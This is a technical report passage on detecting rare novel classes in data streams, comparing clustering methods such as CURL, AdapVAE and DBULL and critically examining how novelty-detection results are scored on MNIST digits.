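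**CURL.** *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Rao, Visin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that, like AdapVAE, combines a variational autoencoder with a mixture of clusters, but uses a quite different rule for adding clusters. CURL estimates the log-likelihood of each image, a measure of how well the whole model explains it. Images below −200 go into a buffer, and when the buffer reaches a set size, CURL opens a cluster for them. It copies the existing cluster that best accounts for the buffered images, trains the copy on them for a few steps, and then waits 100 training steps before it can open another.

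This rule doesn't check whether the buffered images resemble one another. Rao and colleagues found that some buffers held several digits, because no digit alone had supplied enough outliers to start a cluster. A rare class can therefore help open a new cluster without getting one of its own. They also found that a digit often triggered two expansions, the first for ordinary examples and the second for difficult ones, such as "curly twos".

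The **True Open-World Learner** of Jafarzadeh and colleagues keeps unknown images in a residual set. When the set is large enough, an algorithm called Finch groups the images by their nearest neighbours, and the learner considers only clusters of at least 20 images. This minimum is the larger of two limits. Some of the classifiers that learn the new classes need about 5 examples to work properly, and the limit of 20 is meant to stop one class from being split into many small ones.

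A cluster can also be too broad, for instance when photographs of both birds and flowers link the two subjects. Jafarzadeh and colleagues noticed that mixed clusters tend to be more spread out, so they trained a simple classifier to reject clusters on that basis. Images outside the accepted clusters stay in the residual set, with no time limit.

### The smallest share a buffer can detect

Suppose a rule needs 50 fives in the buffer, 80% of the fives get there, and the buffer covers the last 2,000 inputs. The expected number of fives in the buffer is

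share × 0.8 × 2,000

which reaches 50 when the share is 3.1%. The actual number varies from one window to the next. If the fives arrive independently and at random, it approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The table gives the chance that one window has enough fives, for a minimum of 50 and for a minimum of 20.

| Share of fives | Expected in buffer | Chance of at least 50 | Chance of at least 20 |
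|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | Practically zero | 19% |
| 1.25% | 20 | Practically zero | 53% |
| 2.5% | 40 | 7% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.1% | 50 | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 64 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

With a minimum of 50, the fives go from almost never reaching the minimum to almost always reaching it as their share rises from 2.5% to 4%. A nine-in-ten chance of reaching it in a single window requires a share of about 3.7%, compared with about 1.6% for a minimum of 20. These are best cases, since the fives must still pass whatever similarity test comes next.

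More windows help a class that is close to the minimum. At 2.5%, ten separate windows give about a 52% chance that at least one has 50 fives. At 1%, even thousands of windows would make no practical difference. Bursts matter much more. If the hundred fives in the running example arrive close together, about 80 reach the buffer at once, which is well above the minimum.

The 80% figure depends on separation. In one dimension, suppose the boundary leaves out the 5% of the known class that lies nearest the fives. At a separation of 2.5, about 80% of the fives fall beyond it. At 1.5, only 44% do, which raises the break-even share from 3.1% to 5.7%. At 4, 99% do, but the share falls only to 2.5%, and greater separation cannot lower it further, because 2.5% of 2,000 is 50. A very distant class can still be too rare for this kind of rule, whereas in k-means and the Dirichlet process mixture, greater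 distance can make up for a smaller share.

### Lower thresholds and longer memories

Requiring fewer examples shortens the wait, but makes it easier for strays from the known classes to trigger a detection. At a share of 4%, collecting 20 fives instead of 50 cuts the wait from about 1,560 inputs to 625. But if 5% of familiar inputs fall outside the boundary, a window of 2,000 inputs that puts 50 fives in the buffer also puts about 97 strays there. A rule that only counted buffered inputs would reach 50 after about 1,000 inputs without a single five. Testing the buffered inputs for similarity doesn't entirely solve the problem, since a few dozen strays in the same unusual handwriting do resemble one another.

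Masud and colleagues varied q in ECSMiner. The system wrongly called fewer familiar examples novel as q rose to about 200, but it missed new classes when q was very large. They recommend values from 20 to 100. In MINAS, de Faria and colleagues tried starting the search at 50 unfamiliar examples instead of 2,000, along with some other changes, and got more new groups. These changes gave the best results on one artificial dataset, but searching more often didn't reduce the error on network intrusion data. CURL's likelihood threshold has a similar effect. The number of clusters rose from 12 to 71 as Rao and colleagues made it easier for images to enter the buffer.

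A longer buffer lets a method detect rarer classes with the same minimum number of examples. If the buffer covered 10,000 inputs instead of 2,000, a class at 1% would supply 80 examples and pass a minimum of 50 almost every time. When Masud and colleagues tested MineClass, larger chunks led to fewer missed examples of new classes and slightly more false alarms. On real data, most of the change came before the chunk size reached 4,000. In ECSMiner, chunks above 2,000 increased the overall error because the system waited longer to train each new classifier.

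A longer memory doesn't make the fives easier to pick out, because strays accumulate at the same rate as before. The True Open-World Learner has no time limit, so it would collect 20 fives even at a share of 0.1%. That would take about 25,000 inputs, and it would also collect about 1,250 strays in that time.

Drift also makes old examples misleading. Suppose that only a few people switch to open-topped fours, and ten of these reach the buffer in every 2,000 inputs. A buffer that covers 2,000 inputs never has enough of them to form a group of 20 or 50. A buffer that covers 20,000 has a hundred similar fours, which the method can easily mistake for a new digit. For this reason, MINAS discards old examples, and ECSMiner rechecks its buffer whenever its classifiers change, removing any outlier that a newer classifier recognises. Both precautions help keep a drifting class from looking new, but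 discarding old examples also removes the early members of a new class that arrives slowly.

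## How are missed, partial and split detections scored?

A rule that creates new clusters readily finds smaller classes but also raises more false alarms, so a fair comparison between rules has to count both missed classes and false alarms. The counting starts from a table with a row for each true class and a column for each cluster, where each cell holds the number of examples of that class in that cluster. Most scores summarize this table, but different scores can lead to very different judgments of the same result.

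### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 200 fives arrive in a stream of 10,000 images, and the model puts 152 of the fives in a new cluster along with 8 images of other digits. Precision is then 152 ÷ 160, or 95%, and recall is 152 ÷ 200, or 76%.

F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the lower value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 84%

A cluster with all 200 fives and 74 other images would also have an F1 of 84%, with 73% precision and 100% recall. It loses none of the fives, but the first cluster is easier for a person to recognise, and F1 doesn't show this difference.

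Suppose the model misses the class, and all 200 fives join the cluster for threes. Recall is 0. Precision is undefined because, with no new cluster, the calculation would divide zero by zero. Researchers often set it to 0, which makes F1 0 as well.

This matters when researchers average over several runs. Suppose a model finds the fives in three of five runs, with the figures above each time, and misses them in the other two. Average precision is 95% if the researchers drop the two misses and 57% if they count them as zeros. Average recall is 46% either way, but it would also be 46% if every run found a little under half of the fives, so the number of runs in which a new cluster formed is worth reporting separately.

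### Which cluster stands for the class?

In a third case, 2,000 fives arrive and the model splits them between two new clusters, 1,100 in one and 900 in the other, with no other digits in either. Calculating recall requires first deciding which cluster represents the fives.

One option is to score only the best single match, here the larger cluster, which gives a recall of 55%. The match should be chosen only from new clusters. Otherwise the 200 missed fives would be matched to the threes' cluster, with 100% recall but only 9% precision.

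One-to-one matching pairs classes with clusters, using each cluster at most once, and picks the pairing that matches the most examples. It also gives 55% here, but it differs from the best single match when two classes share a cluster. If 500 fives and 400 sixes all went into one new cluster, the best single match would give both digits a recall of 100%, whereas one-to-one matching would give the fives 100% and the sixes 0%.

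Researchers can also merge every cluster in which fives are the majority, which raises recall to 100%. Gaudreault describes a similar convention from de Faria and others, who give each new cluster the most frequent true label among its members.

Pair counting avoids the choice. The 2,000 fives form 1,999,000 pairs, and in 1,009,000 of them both fives are in the same cluster, so recall is about 50.5%. B-cubed, a related measure, finds the fraction of all the fives that are in each five's cluster, then averages over the fives. The fraction is 55% for 1,100 of them and 45% for the other 900, so the average is 50.5%.

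The table shows recall in all three cases, assuming that any fives outside the new clusters are in the threes' cluster.

| Convention | 152 of 200 found | All 200 missed | 2,000 split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single new cluster | 76% | 0% | 55% |
| Merge majority clusters | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| B-cubed | 63.5% | 100% | 50.5% |

B-cubed recall is highest for the class that the model missed, because the missed fives are all in one cluster and recall doesn't depend on what else is in it. B-cubed precision, which averages the fraction of each five's cluster that consists of fives, is 9% for the missed class, so the two figures need to be read together.

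Scoring by the best single match makes a split look the same as a partial detection. The model separated every five from the known digits, but its recall is 55%, as if it had missed 900 of them.

Merging the two clusters of fives credits the model for finding both, but it uses labels that a deployed model doesn't have. Someone would have to recognise that both clusters contain fives. Recall after merging therefore describes the model together with a reviewer who makes no mistakes. If a model gave each of the 2,000 fives its own cluster, it would have perfect precision and recall after merging, but the reviewer would have to inspect 2,000 clusters. The number of clusters should always accompany a merged score.

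The majority rule can also understate how well a rare class is detected. Suppose fives make up 1% of the stream and a new cluster holds 40 fives and 60 oddly written threes. The fives are 40 times as common there as in the stream, and a person looking through the cluster would soon notice them. But the threes are the majority, so the cluster adds nothing to the recall of the fives.

A single paper can use more than one convention. In one test of AdapVAE, Zhao and colleagues merged two clusters of fives before calculating recall, but in another they listed three clusters of ones separately. Merging those three clusters would have given a recall of 98% for that digit.

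The effect on published scores can be large. In *Brain-Inspired Perspective on Configurations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that standard matching methods fail when the number of clusters differs from the number of classes. They wrote an algorithm that undoes merges and splits by comparing the clusters with the true classes, and applied it before computing their scores. On Salinas, a set of aerial images of farmland, this raised the adjusted Rand index (explained below) of the same clustering from 0.82 to 0.92. It made no difference on a set of pictures from infant studies.

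### Scores for the whole dataset

Some scores compare all the clusters with all the classes at once. Several of them rely on entropy, which measures how uncertain one is about an example's class before seeing which cluster it's in:

H(class) = −sum over classes of share × ln(share)

H(class given cluster) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the cluster. It is zero if every cluster contains a single class. Swapping the roles of class and cluster gives two scores:

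homogeneity = 1 − H(class given cluster) ÷ H(class)

completeness = 1 − H(cluster given class) ÷ H(cluster)

Homogeneity is 100% when no cluster mixes classes, and completeness is 100% when no class is divided among clusters. Splitting a cluster cannot lower homogeneity. When Zhao and colleagues trained the autoencoder and the Dirichlet process mixture separately, the mixture divided the ten digits of MNIST into 19 to 26 clusters and had the highest homogeneity of the four methods they compared. By their formula, a fall in AdapVAE's homogeneity must have come from more mixing between digits, although they attribute it to a split of the fives.

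The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness, with a setting that can give one of them more weight. Normalised mutual information (NMI) starts from the mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the class:

NMI = 2 × mutual information ÷ (H(class) + H(cluster))

With equal weights, this is the V-measure. Zhao and colleagues give both formulas, yet report 85.72% for one and 85.65% for the other on the same MNIST runs. Their figures match a version of NMI that divides by the geometric mean of the two entropies. The difference is trivial here, but NMI scores from two papers may not be the same quantity.

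The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of examples. A pair is "together" if both examples have the same class and the same cluster:

ARI = (pairs together − pairs expected by chance) ÷ (highest possible number − pairs expected by chance)

The number of pairs expected to share both a class and a cluster by chance is the number of same-class pairs times the number of same-cluster pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The formula uses the average of the same-class and same-cluster counts as the maximum. A random grouping scores about 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

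The table shows these scores for a rare class, using the stream of 10,000 images with 100 fives and 1,980 of each known digit. One model groups the known digits perfectly but puts all the fives in with the threes. Another groups the fives perfectly but splits the ones into two equal clusters. The last row shows the first model's error again, but with 2,000 fives and 1,600 of each known digit.

| Result | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure | ARI |
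|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 100 fives | 97.6% | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Finds 100 fives, splits the ones | 100% | 92.3% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Misses 2,000 fives | 86.2% | 100% | 92.6% | 80.1% |

Missing a class that makes up 1% of the data lowers ARI by 1.2 points. That drop is too small to notice, since the standard error of AdapVAE's ARI was 2.35 points over five runs when Zhao and colleagues ran it on all ten digits. Splitting the ones lowers ARI by more than five times as much, although it is the less harmful mistake. Anyone tuning for ARI or V-measure would tend to choose a model that misses the fives over one that splits the ones.

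At a share of 20%, the same complete failure lowers the score by about 20 points. As the share rises, the class counts for more in a whole-dataset score, so a change in that score may not mean that the model has become better or worse at finding the class.

Gaudreault recommends adjusted mutual information (AMI), a relative of NMI, for streams with several novel classes. AMI needs no matching between clusters and classes, penalises unnecessary clusters, and subtracts the score a random grouping would get. He also lists its suitability for unbalanced data as an advantage, but in the example above, the model that misses the fives has an AMI of 98.8%. The correction for chance is tiny with so many examples and so few clusters.

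De Faria and others tried to solve a different problem, that of models gaining from many small clusters. As Gaudreault describes it, their score adds a charge for every cluster to an error term:

score = −2 ln(1 − combined error) + 2 × number of clusters ÷ ln(number of examples)

For each class, the combined error averages the fraction of its examples that the model misses and the fraction of other examples that it wrongly includes, then weights the result by the size of the class. The score adds a penalty for each cluster to a term based on this error, and lower is better. With 10,000 examples, each cluster adds 0.22. Missing the new class of 100 fives produces a combined error of 0.6%, which adds only 0.01. The model that misses them therefore scores 1.10, while a perfect model scores 1.30 because of the penalty for a sixth cluster. With five known digits of equal size, finding the new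 class improves the score only if the class makes up more than about 17% of the stream. De Faria and others meant people to read the combined error alongside this score, but an error of 0.6% is unlikely to alert them that the model missed a whole class.

### Error rates for streams

Research on streams often uses three error rates, which Masud and colleagues define as follows:

missed rate = novel examples taken for known ÷ all novel examples

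false novelty rate = known examples taken for novel ÷ all known examples

total error = all misclassified examples ÷ all examples

Papers usually call the first two M_new and F_new. The total error also includes known examples assigned to the wrong known class, such as a 3 mistaken for a 2. Each rate has its own denominator, so M_new and F_new don't add up to the total error.

Their tests show that total error can be low even when a method misses most novel examples. The data were records of network connections, some of them attacks, and new kinds of attack appeared over time. One baseline used OLINDDA with a single model of "normal" data, and added each new class to that model after finding it. With decision trees as the classifiers, its total error was 6.7%, but it missed 96.9% of the novel examples. A version with a separate OLINDDA model for each class had a slightly lower total error,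 5.8%, and missed 13.2%.

Gaudreault proposes combining the missed rate and the false novelty rate into a single score, M1. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of novel examples that the model doesn't take for known and the fraction of known examples that it doesn't take for novel. A more general version lets the user weight one fraction more heavily. If the model completely misses the only novel class, M1 is 0, however rare that class is. For the two baselines above, M1 is about 6% and 91%, which reflects the difference between them much better.

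But M1 ignores precision. A detector that catches all 100 fives but also flags 5% of the known images has an M1 of 97% and an F1 of only 29%, because most of its flags are false alarms. Someone who has to check every flag would learn more from F1. For someone who mainly wants to know whether the detector separates new from old, M1 has the advantage of not changing with the new class's share.

None of the three error rates measures whether the novel examples form a group. An example counts as found if the model assigns it to any new cluster, so the missed rate is the same whether a class ends up in one new cluster or is split across forty. Gaudreault points out that examples waiting in a buffer usually count as novel too. A model that left every novel example in its buffer and never created a cluster would then have a missed rate of zero.

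De Faria and others leave buffered examples out of their error calculation and report them separately as an unknown rate. This can also make a model look better than it is. If 90 of the 100 fives are still in the buffer and the other 10 are in a new cluster, a recall that ignores the buffer is 100%. The problem does show up in the unknown rate, because that rate averages over classes instead of examples. If the buffer holds no images of the other five digits, the unknown rate is 15%, although the 90 fives are less than 1% of the stream.

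### Delay and scores that follow the stream

A model that detects the fives after 50 examples may end up with almost the same recall as one that detects them only after 500, if enough fives arrive later. The extra delay could matter a great deal when detecting fraud or network attacks.

Gaudreault's "time to detection" is the number of examples of a novel class that arrive from its first appearance until the model first assigns it to a new cluster. It counts only examples of that class, so two classes with the same time to detection can take very different numbers of images to detect. For example, 50 fives take about 5,000 images to arrive if fives make up 1% of the images, but about 500 if they make up 10%. The definition also sets no minimum for precision or recall, so a single five placed in a new cluster of smudges could count as a detection.

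If a model never finds a class, there is no delay to measure, and Gaudreault left such cases out when he looked for the longest delays. Leaving them out is hard to avoid, but it can favour a worse model. Suppose one model finds ten novel classes, five after 40 examples and five after 400, for an average of 220. Another finds only the five easy ones, also after 40 examples each, so its average is 40 and it looks more than five times as fast. Delays are comparable only if the number of missed classes is reported with them.

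His second measure, "time to classification", is a running average of how many examples the model marks as unknown before it gives a class any other label, even a wrong one. If the model immediately groups every five with the threes, it marks none of them as unknown, so a missed class can have an excellent time to classification.

The score also depends on the deadline. Masud and colleagues score the label ECSMiner has given by its deadline, even if later evidence would change it. On data about forest types, the missed rate fell when they allowed more time.

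A final score also can't show when a model improved or failed. Gaudreault therefore plots M1 and AMI throughout the stream. In more than 1,300 experiments, he found that the two can respond quite differently to the same change. One example is ECHO, a stream classifier that selects some examples for labelling as it runs. When he increased the proportion of known classes from 20% to 60%, ECHO became much better at telling the classes apart, and its average AMI rose by 0.205. Its M1 rose by only 0.016 because it was hardly better at distinguishing new classes from known ones.

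How researchers build a test stream can also change these scores. On SensIT, a sensor dataset, ECSMiner needed 2,989 examples to detect a new class when it was initially trained on 20% of the known examples, and 13,898 when it was trained on 80%. Gaudreault asks researchers to report that percentage, the proportion of classes known at the start, the time between new classes, and how tightly each class's examples bunch together in the stream.

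Drift detectors raise an alarm about a whole chunk of data instead of labelling single examples. Komorniczak scores them by the distance from each alarm to the nearest real change, such as the arrival of a novel class, and the distance from each real change to the nearest alarm. Both are needed, because an alarm in every chunk would make the second distance zero but the first one large.

### When "recall" refers to the known classes

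Precision and recall depend on which examples count as positive. In this report and in the definitions that Gaudreault collects, novel examples are positive. Some papers do the opposite. For example, Komorniczak treats known inputs as positive when testing OWADD, a method that labels inputs as known or unknown. "Recall" is then the fraction of known inputs that the method labels as known, "specificity" is the fraction of novel inputs that it labels as unknown, and "balanced accuracy" is the average of the two.

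Suppose a stream contains 100 fives, which are the new class, and 9,900 familiar images, and a detector labels every image as known. If the fives are the positive class, its recall is 0. If the familiar images are the positive class, its recall is 100%, its precision is 99% and its F1 is 99.5%. A reader who saw only the 100% recall and assumed it referred to the fives would think the detector had found them all. Komorniczak guards against this misreading by reporting specificity, which would be 0 here, and balanced accuracy, which would be 50%.

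## What happened when the new class's share rose from 1% to 20%?

The running example, in which fives appear among the digits 0 to 4, comes from the 2019 AdapVAE paper, which reports an early controlled test of the new class's share. Zhao and colleagues made fives 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the 10,000 new images and ran each version five times. They chose the digit 5 because, in a separate test described below, AdapVAE had recovered a smaller fraction of the fives than of any other digit.

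According to the paper, the new images contained equal numbers of each digit. If that included the fives, they would always make up one sixth of the stream, so it presumably applies only to the old digits.

| Share of fives | Fives in total | Average per batch of 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | No new cluster for the fives |
| 2% | 200 | 20 | A new cluster with 76.1% of the fives |
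| 5% | 500 | 50 | Higher recall |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Higher recall |
| 15% | 1,500 | 150 | Higher recall |
| 20% | 2,000 | 200 | Two new clusters of fives |

Recall rose with the share, although the text gives no exact figures for the higher shares. At 20%, two clusters held fives in different handwriting styles, and recall counts both together. The image the model generates from the centre of the fives' cluster also became clearer as the share rose. At every share, one cluster mixed all the digits, so some of the fives at 1% may have ended up there instead of with the digits 0 to 4.

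### The jump between 1% and 2%

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdapVAE has good sensitivity to new clusters. That seems fair for a class at 2% of the stream, but the result doesn't give a smallest detectable share as defined earlier, which requires a probability of detection. They don't state in the text how many of the five runs produced a cluster at either share. If 76.1% is an average, it could come from four runs that found 95% of the fives and one that found none.

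It's also unclear why the model missed the other quarter of the fives. At a share of 2%, the 48 missed fives are about as many as arrive in the first two or three batches. If AdapVAE opened the cluster in the third batch, and Zhao and colleagues scored each image by the cluster it joined on arrival, recall would be about 76% even if the model grouped every later five correctly. If they instead reassigned all the images after the last batch, the missed fives probably looked too much like other digits. They don't specify which they did, so the rise in recall at higher shares could come from earlier detection, better separation or both.

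### Why the overall scores fell

Recall rose, but the adjusted Rand index (ARI) and homogeneity fell. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drops to the split at 20%, but a split can't lower homogeneity, so the clusters must also have become more mixed.

Mixing and recall can both increase, because a small missed fraction of a large class can contain more images than a large missed fraction of a small one. The table below uses the reported recall at 2% and a made-up recall of 90% at 20%. It assumes that the missed fives all join the threes and that the model makes no other errors.

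| Share | Recall | Fives with the threes | Clusters of fives | Homogeneity | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76% | 48 | 1 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 90% | 200 | 1 | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| 20% | 90% | 200 | 2 | 96.5% | 88.9% |

Both scores fall even without a split, although the model has become better at finding fives. The split then lowers ARI by another six points. In the real test, ARI probably fell because of both the missed fives and the split.

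### Share or count?

Every version of the test had ten batches of 1,000 images, so doubling the share of fives also doubled their number in each batch and in the whole stream. Any of these three increases could explain why a cluster appeared at 2%. Testing streams with other batch sizes would help to tell them apart.

| Stream | Share | Fives per batch | Fives in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 batches of 1,000 (original) | 1% | 10 | 100 |
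| 10 batches of 1,000 (original) | 2% | 20 | 200 |
| 20 batches of 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 200 |
| 10 batches of 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 200 |
| 20 batches of 500 | 2% | 10 | 200 |

If AdapVAE found the fives in ten batches of 2,000 images but missed them in 20 batches of 1,000, the number of fives in memory at one time would matter more than their share. There is some reason to expect this, since AdapVAE can only propose a cluster from images in the current batch. But if each batch had ten fives, and AdapVAE found them in 20 batches of 500 but missed them in 20 batches of 1,000, the share would matter.

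The test also used only one new digit, 5. Zhao and colleagues chose it as a hard case, so AdapVAE might detect an easier digit, such as 4, at 1%. However, they found 5 to be the hardest digit when it made up about half the stream, and it may not be the hardest at 1%. The fives were also easier to detect in the share test because the known digits didn't include eights, which AdapVAE sometimes confuses with fives.

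### The encoder or the birth move?

AdapVAE could have missed the fives at 1% for at least two reasons. The encoder may have placed them so close to other digits that a separate cluster didn't improve the fit enough to offset its penalty. Or the birth move, which proposes extra clusters, may never have proposed a suitable one.

The earlier penalty calculation doesn't settle what caused the jump. For half a batch, increasing the number of fives from five to ten reduces the required distance from 3.9 spreads to 3.7 in one dimension, and from 5.1 to 4.4 in ten dimensions. Fives that lay between those distances would produce the observed jump. Even if the fives lay much farther away, the jump would also occur if the birth move needed about ten of them in a half-batch to propose a useful cluster.

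Adding a cluster at the fives' true centre before the stream begins could test this. If the cluster survived and filled with fives when their share was 1%, the birth move was probably the obstacle. If the merge moves removed it, the embeddings or the penalty would be the more likely cause.

Raising the share can also change the embeddings, because AdapVAE keeps training its encoder and decoder as images arrive. With more fives, both networks have more chances to learn what a five looks like. Generated images were clearer at higher shares, which suggests that this happened, at least in the decoder. Raising the share may therefore have increased the separation too. Repeating the test with a fixed encoder would show how much of the effect remained.

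Zhao and colleagues also initialised the networks with a pretrained autoencoder from VaDE, an earlier method for clustering a complete dataset. They don't say which digits the autoencoder was trained on. If these included fives, the encoder had already been trained on the class that was new to the clusters, so the test would be easier than detecting a kind of input that no part of the system had been trained on.

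### When half the images are fives

The separate test gave AdapVAE two new digits at a time, in numerical order, from zeros and ones to eights and nines. The only images of earlier digits alongside each new pair were ones AdapVAE had generated. Zhao and colleagues report that the new digits immediately got their own clusters. The table gives the average precision and recall for all ten digits.

| New digit | Precision | Recall |
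|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.60% |
| 1, first cluster | 100% | 50.46% |
| 1, second cluster | 100% | 37.13% |
| 1, third cluster | 81.68% | 10.34% |
| 2 | 92.96% | 99.64% |
| 3 | 99.21% | 95.20% |
| 4 | 98.80% | 99.62% |
| 5 | 99.64% | 77.45% |
| 6 | 99.64% | 97.03% |
| 7 | 97.52% | 97.80% |
| 8 | 88.03% | 98.57% |
| 9 | 83.47% | 96.29% |

Every digit except the fives and the split ones had a recall above 95%. AdapVAE missed roughly 1,100 of about 5,000 fives, more than five times the total number of fives at a 2% share, so a shortage of examples can hardly explain the misses. The standard error of the fives' recall was 5.36 points, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 12 points, so some runs probably did much better than others.

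Resemblance to other digits is a more likely cause. CURL, the system that opens a cluster when its buffer of poorly explained images fills up, has similar trouble. When Rao and colleagues gave it the digits one class at a time, it mostly confused similar ones, such as threes and fives or sevens and nines.

The fives' cluster was too small, but its precision was 99.64%, meaning almost all the images in it were fives. AdapVAE may have recognised the typical fives and left one or more unusual styles with the older digits. It's hard to know how demanding this precision test was, because the only threes in the data at that point were generated ones, and Zhao and colleagues don't say which images they used for scoring.

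The recall of 77.45% in the paired test is close to the 76.1% in the share test, but comparing them doesn't show what happens when the share rises from 2% to 50%, because the conditions differed. In the share test, the model already knew the fours, and real images of all the known digits kept arriving. In the paired test, the fours were new along with the fives, and the older digits appeared only as generated images. Recall in the share test also continued to rise above 76.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that about a quarter of the fives are too ambiguous to find.

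### DBULL, CURL and the missing replication

DBULL, AdapVAE's successor, went through a similar sequence of digit pairs. Zhao and colleagues report that it had 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 clusters after the five successive pairs. The digit 1 again had three clusters, and every other digit had one. After the last pair, the researchers found no significant loss of performance on 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. That list again leaves out 5. It also leaves out 2 and 7, and DBULL confused some 2s and 7s with each other.

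They also ran CURL on the same data. It produced 14 to 16 clusters for the zeros and ones alone, and finished with 23 to 25 for all ten digits. Most of the excess therefore came from the first two digits, and CURL added only about nine clusters for the other eight. This is probably because an untrained model fits almost every image poorly, so many ordinary images go to the buffer. Rao and colleagues report a similar average of 25 clusters at their usual threshold, but a stricter threshold gave them only 12, so the number depends on that setting.

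Rao and colleagues also tried introducing each digit gradually, by increasing its numbers in successive batches. CURL ended with about 45 clusters instead of 25, and its accuracy was 79.4% instead of 77.7%. Accuracy here is the fraction of images whose digit is the most common one in their cluster. CURL therefore still learned digits that arrived gradually, but each digit eventually became common, so the test doesn't show what CURL would do with a class that stayed at 1%.

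The 2021 version of the DBULL paper doesn't repeat the share test in its main text or its three appendices. Zhao and colleagues published the work in *Neural Networks* in 2022. For clustering all ten digits at once, the 2021 paper reports exactly the same averages and standard errors for DBULL as the 2019 paper reports for AdapVAE. Both sets of results probably come from the same runs, so the 2021 figures shouldn't count as separate evidence of how well the method works.

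No later study appears to have replicated the share test on digits. In 2026, Komorniczak varied the share but used artificial tabular data and went no lower than 5%, well above the range where AdapVAE's result changed. A replication should be fairly easy, since MNIST is free and DBULL's code is public.

### Is a split by handwriting style a mistake?

Zhao and colleagues judge extra clusters differently in CURL than in their own models. They call CURL's tendency to form too many clusters a "major drawback" and present DBULL's fewer clusters as an improvement. But when their own models split a digit, they describe the pieces as handwriting styles and sometimes merge them before scoring. Merging may well be reasonable, but it should apply equally to both systems.

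A split is arguably an error because the task was to find digits. Someone who wants to know what has arrived in the stream has to inspect an extra cluster, and gains little from learning that fives come in two styles. With 14 clusters for two digits, the extra inspection becomes a real burden.

The counterargument is that the model received unlabelled images and was never told to look for digits, and an upright 1 and a slanted 1 do look different. Rao and colleagues treat CURL's separate cluster for "curly twos" as a strength, because it lets the model represent difficult examples as well as typical ones. An unsupervised model can also group different digits together by a shared feature. In *Cohort Organized Learning* (2026), which describes another such model, the second-largest group appears to consist of digits with large loops. This is a sensible way to sort handwriting, but it would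 score badly against the usual labels.

On this view, the split at 20% is also an effect of share. With 2,000 fives in the stream, a style used for a fifth of them would have 400 examples, twice as many as the entire class had at 2%. If AdapVAE can open a cluster for 200 fives, it could plausibly open a separate one for 400 fives that share a style.

But a method can produce extra clusters and still mix classes. If CURL had only divided digits by style, each of its clusters would contain a single digit, and its homogeneity would be close to 100%. On MNIST with all the digits available at once, CURL's 34 clusters mixed the digits more than DBULL's 11 to 15 did (76.4% homogeneity against 89.3%). On STL-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, CURL's 50 clusters were instead slightly purer than DBULL's 12 to 15 (80.9% against 77.6%).

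AdapVAE's three clusters of ones are better evidence of real styles. Two contained only ones, and their sizes varied little between runs, with standard errors of less than two points. The third was smaller and less pure, and its precision varied widely. Similar splits across runs are only moderate evidence, though, because every run started from the same pretrained network and could have inherited the split from it.

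A stable, pure split could also be an artifact of the cluster shape that AdapVAE assumes. AdapVAE models each cluster as bell-shaped, with its directions of spread lined up with the axes of the embedding. Suppose people write ones at every angle from upright to strongly slanted, and the embeddings form a long, curved band. No single cluster of this shape would fit the band well, so the model might cover it with two or three. Each would contain only ones, and the typical images would look like distinct styles, but the boundary between the clusters would be arbitrary.

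One way to check whether the styles are separate groups in the embeddings is to count the handwriting samples that lie between the centres of two clusters. If there are few, the groups are separate, regardless of their labels. If there are as many between the centres as near them, the model has divided a continuous range of handwriting. Neither paper reports this check, and their purity and recall figures can't replace it, because both kinds of split could give the same figures.

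## What sets the smallest class that can be found?

AdapVAE missed the fives when they made up 1% of the stream, but another method might have found them in the same data. Some misses come from the algorithm. For example, a birth move may never propose the right cluster, and k-means tends to cut a large class in half. Other misses would happen with any algorithm, because a few fives close to the threes can look like ordinary variation among threes. The encoder can also cause a miss by discarding whatever distinguishes a five before clustering starts.

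### How much a small class adds to the variance

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to look for structure in data with many dimensions, finds the directions in which the data vary most. Two classes with different centres add variance along the line between those centres, so a new class might show up as a direction with unusually high variance.

Suppose the known data form one class with a variance of 1 in every direction, and a new class of the same shape lies at a separation of δ. If the new class has a share of ε, the variance along the line between the centres is

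1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²

With a share of 1% and a separation of 3, this variance is 1.089. Whether the extra 0.089 is detectable depends on the sampling noise. With 10,000 examples in 768 dimensions, that noise alone raises the largest measured variance to about 1.63, even if every true variance is 1. In ten dimensions, the figure is only about 1.06.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out when such a direction stands out. With n examples in p dimensions, the largest measured variance separates from the rest only if some true variance exceeds 1 + √(p/n). The new class is therefore visible to PCA only if

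ε(1 − ε)δ² > √(p/n)

Below this threshold, the largest measured variance behaves as it would without the new class. The table gives the smallest visible share and the matching count at a separation of 3.

| Examples | In 10 dimensions | In 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% (11) | 10.9% (109) |
| 10,000 | 0.35% (35) | 3.2% (318) |
| 100,000 | 0.11% (111) | 0.98% (983) |

The smallest class that clustering can detect depends on the number of examples in the dataset and how well separated the class is from the rest of the data. With ten times as many examples, the smallest detectable class falls as a share of the dataset by a factor of about 3.2, while the number of examples it must contain rises by about the same factor. Separation has a stronger effect, since doubling it cuts the required share to about a quarter.

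The formula gives a smallest detectable class of 1.6% for 500 images, half of one AdapVAE batch, in ten dimensions. This is between the 1% class that AdapVAE missed and the 2% class that it found, but the match is weak evidence for the formula because AdapVAE doesn't use PCA, and the formula would give 0.9% at a separation of 4.

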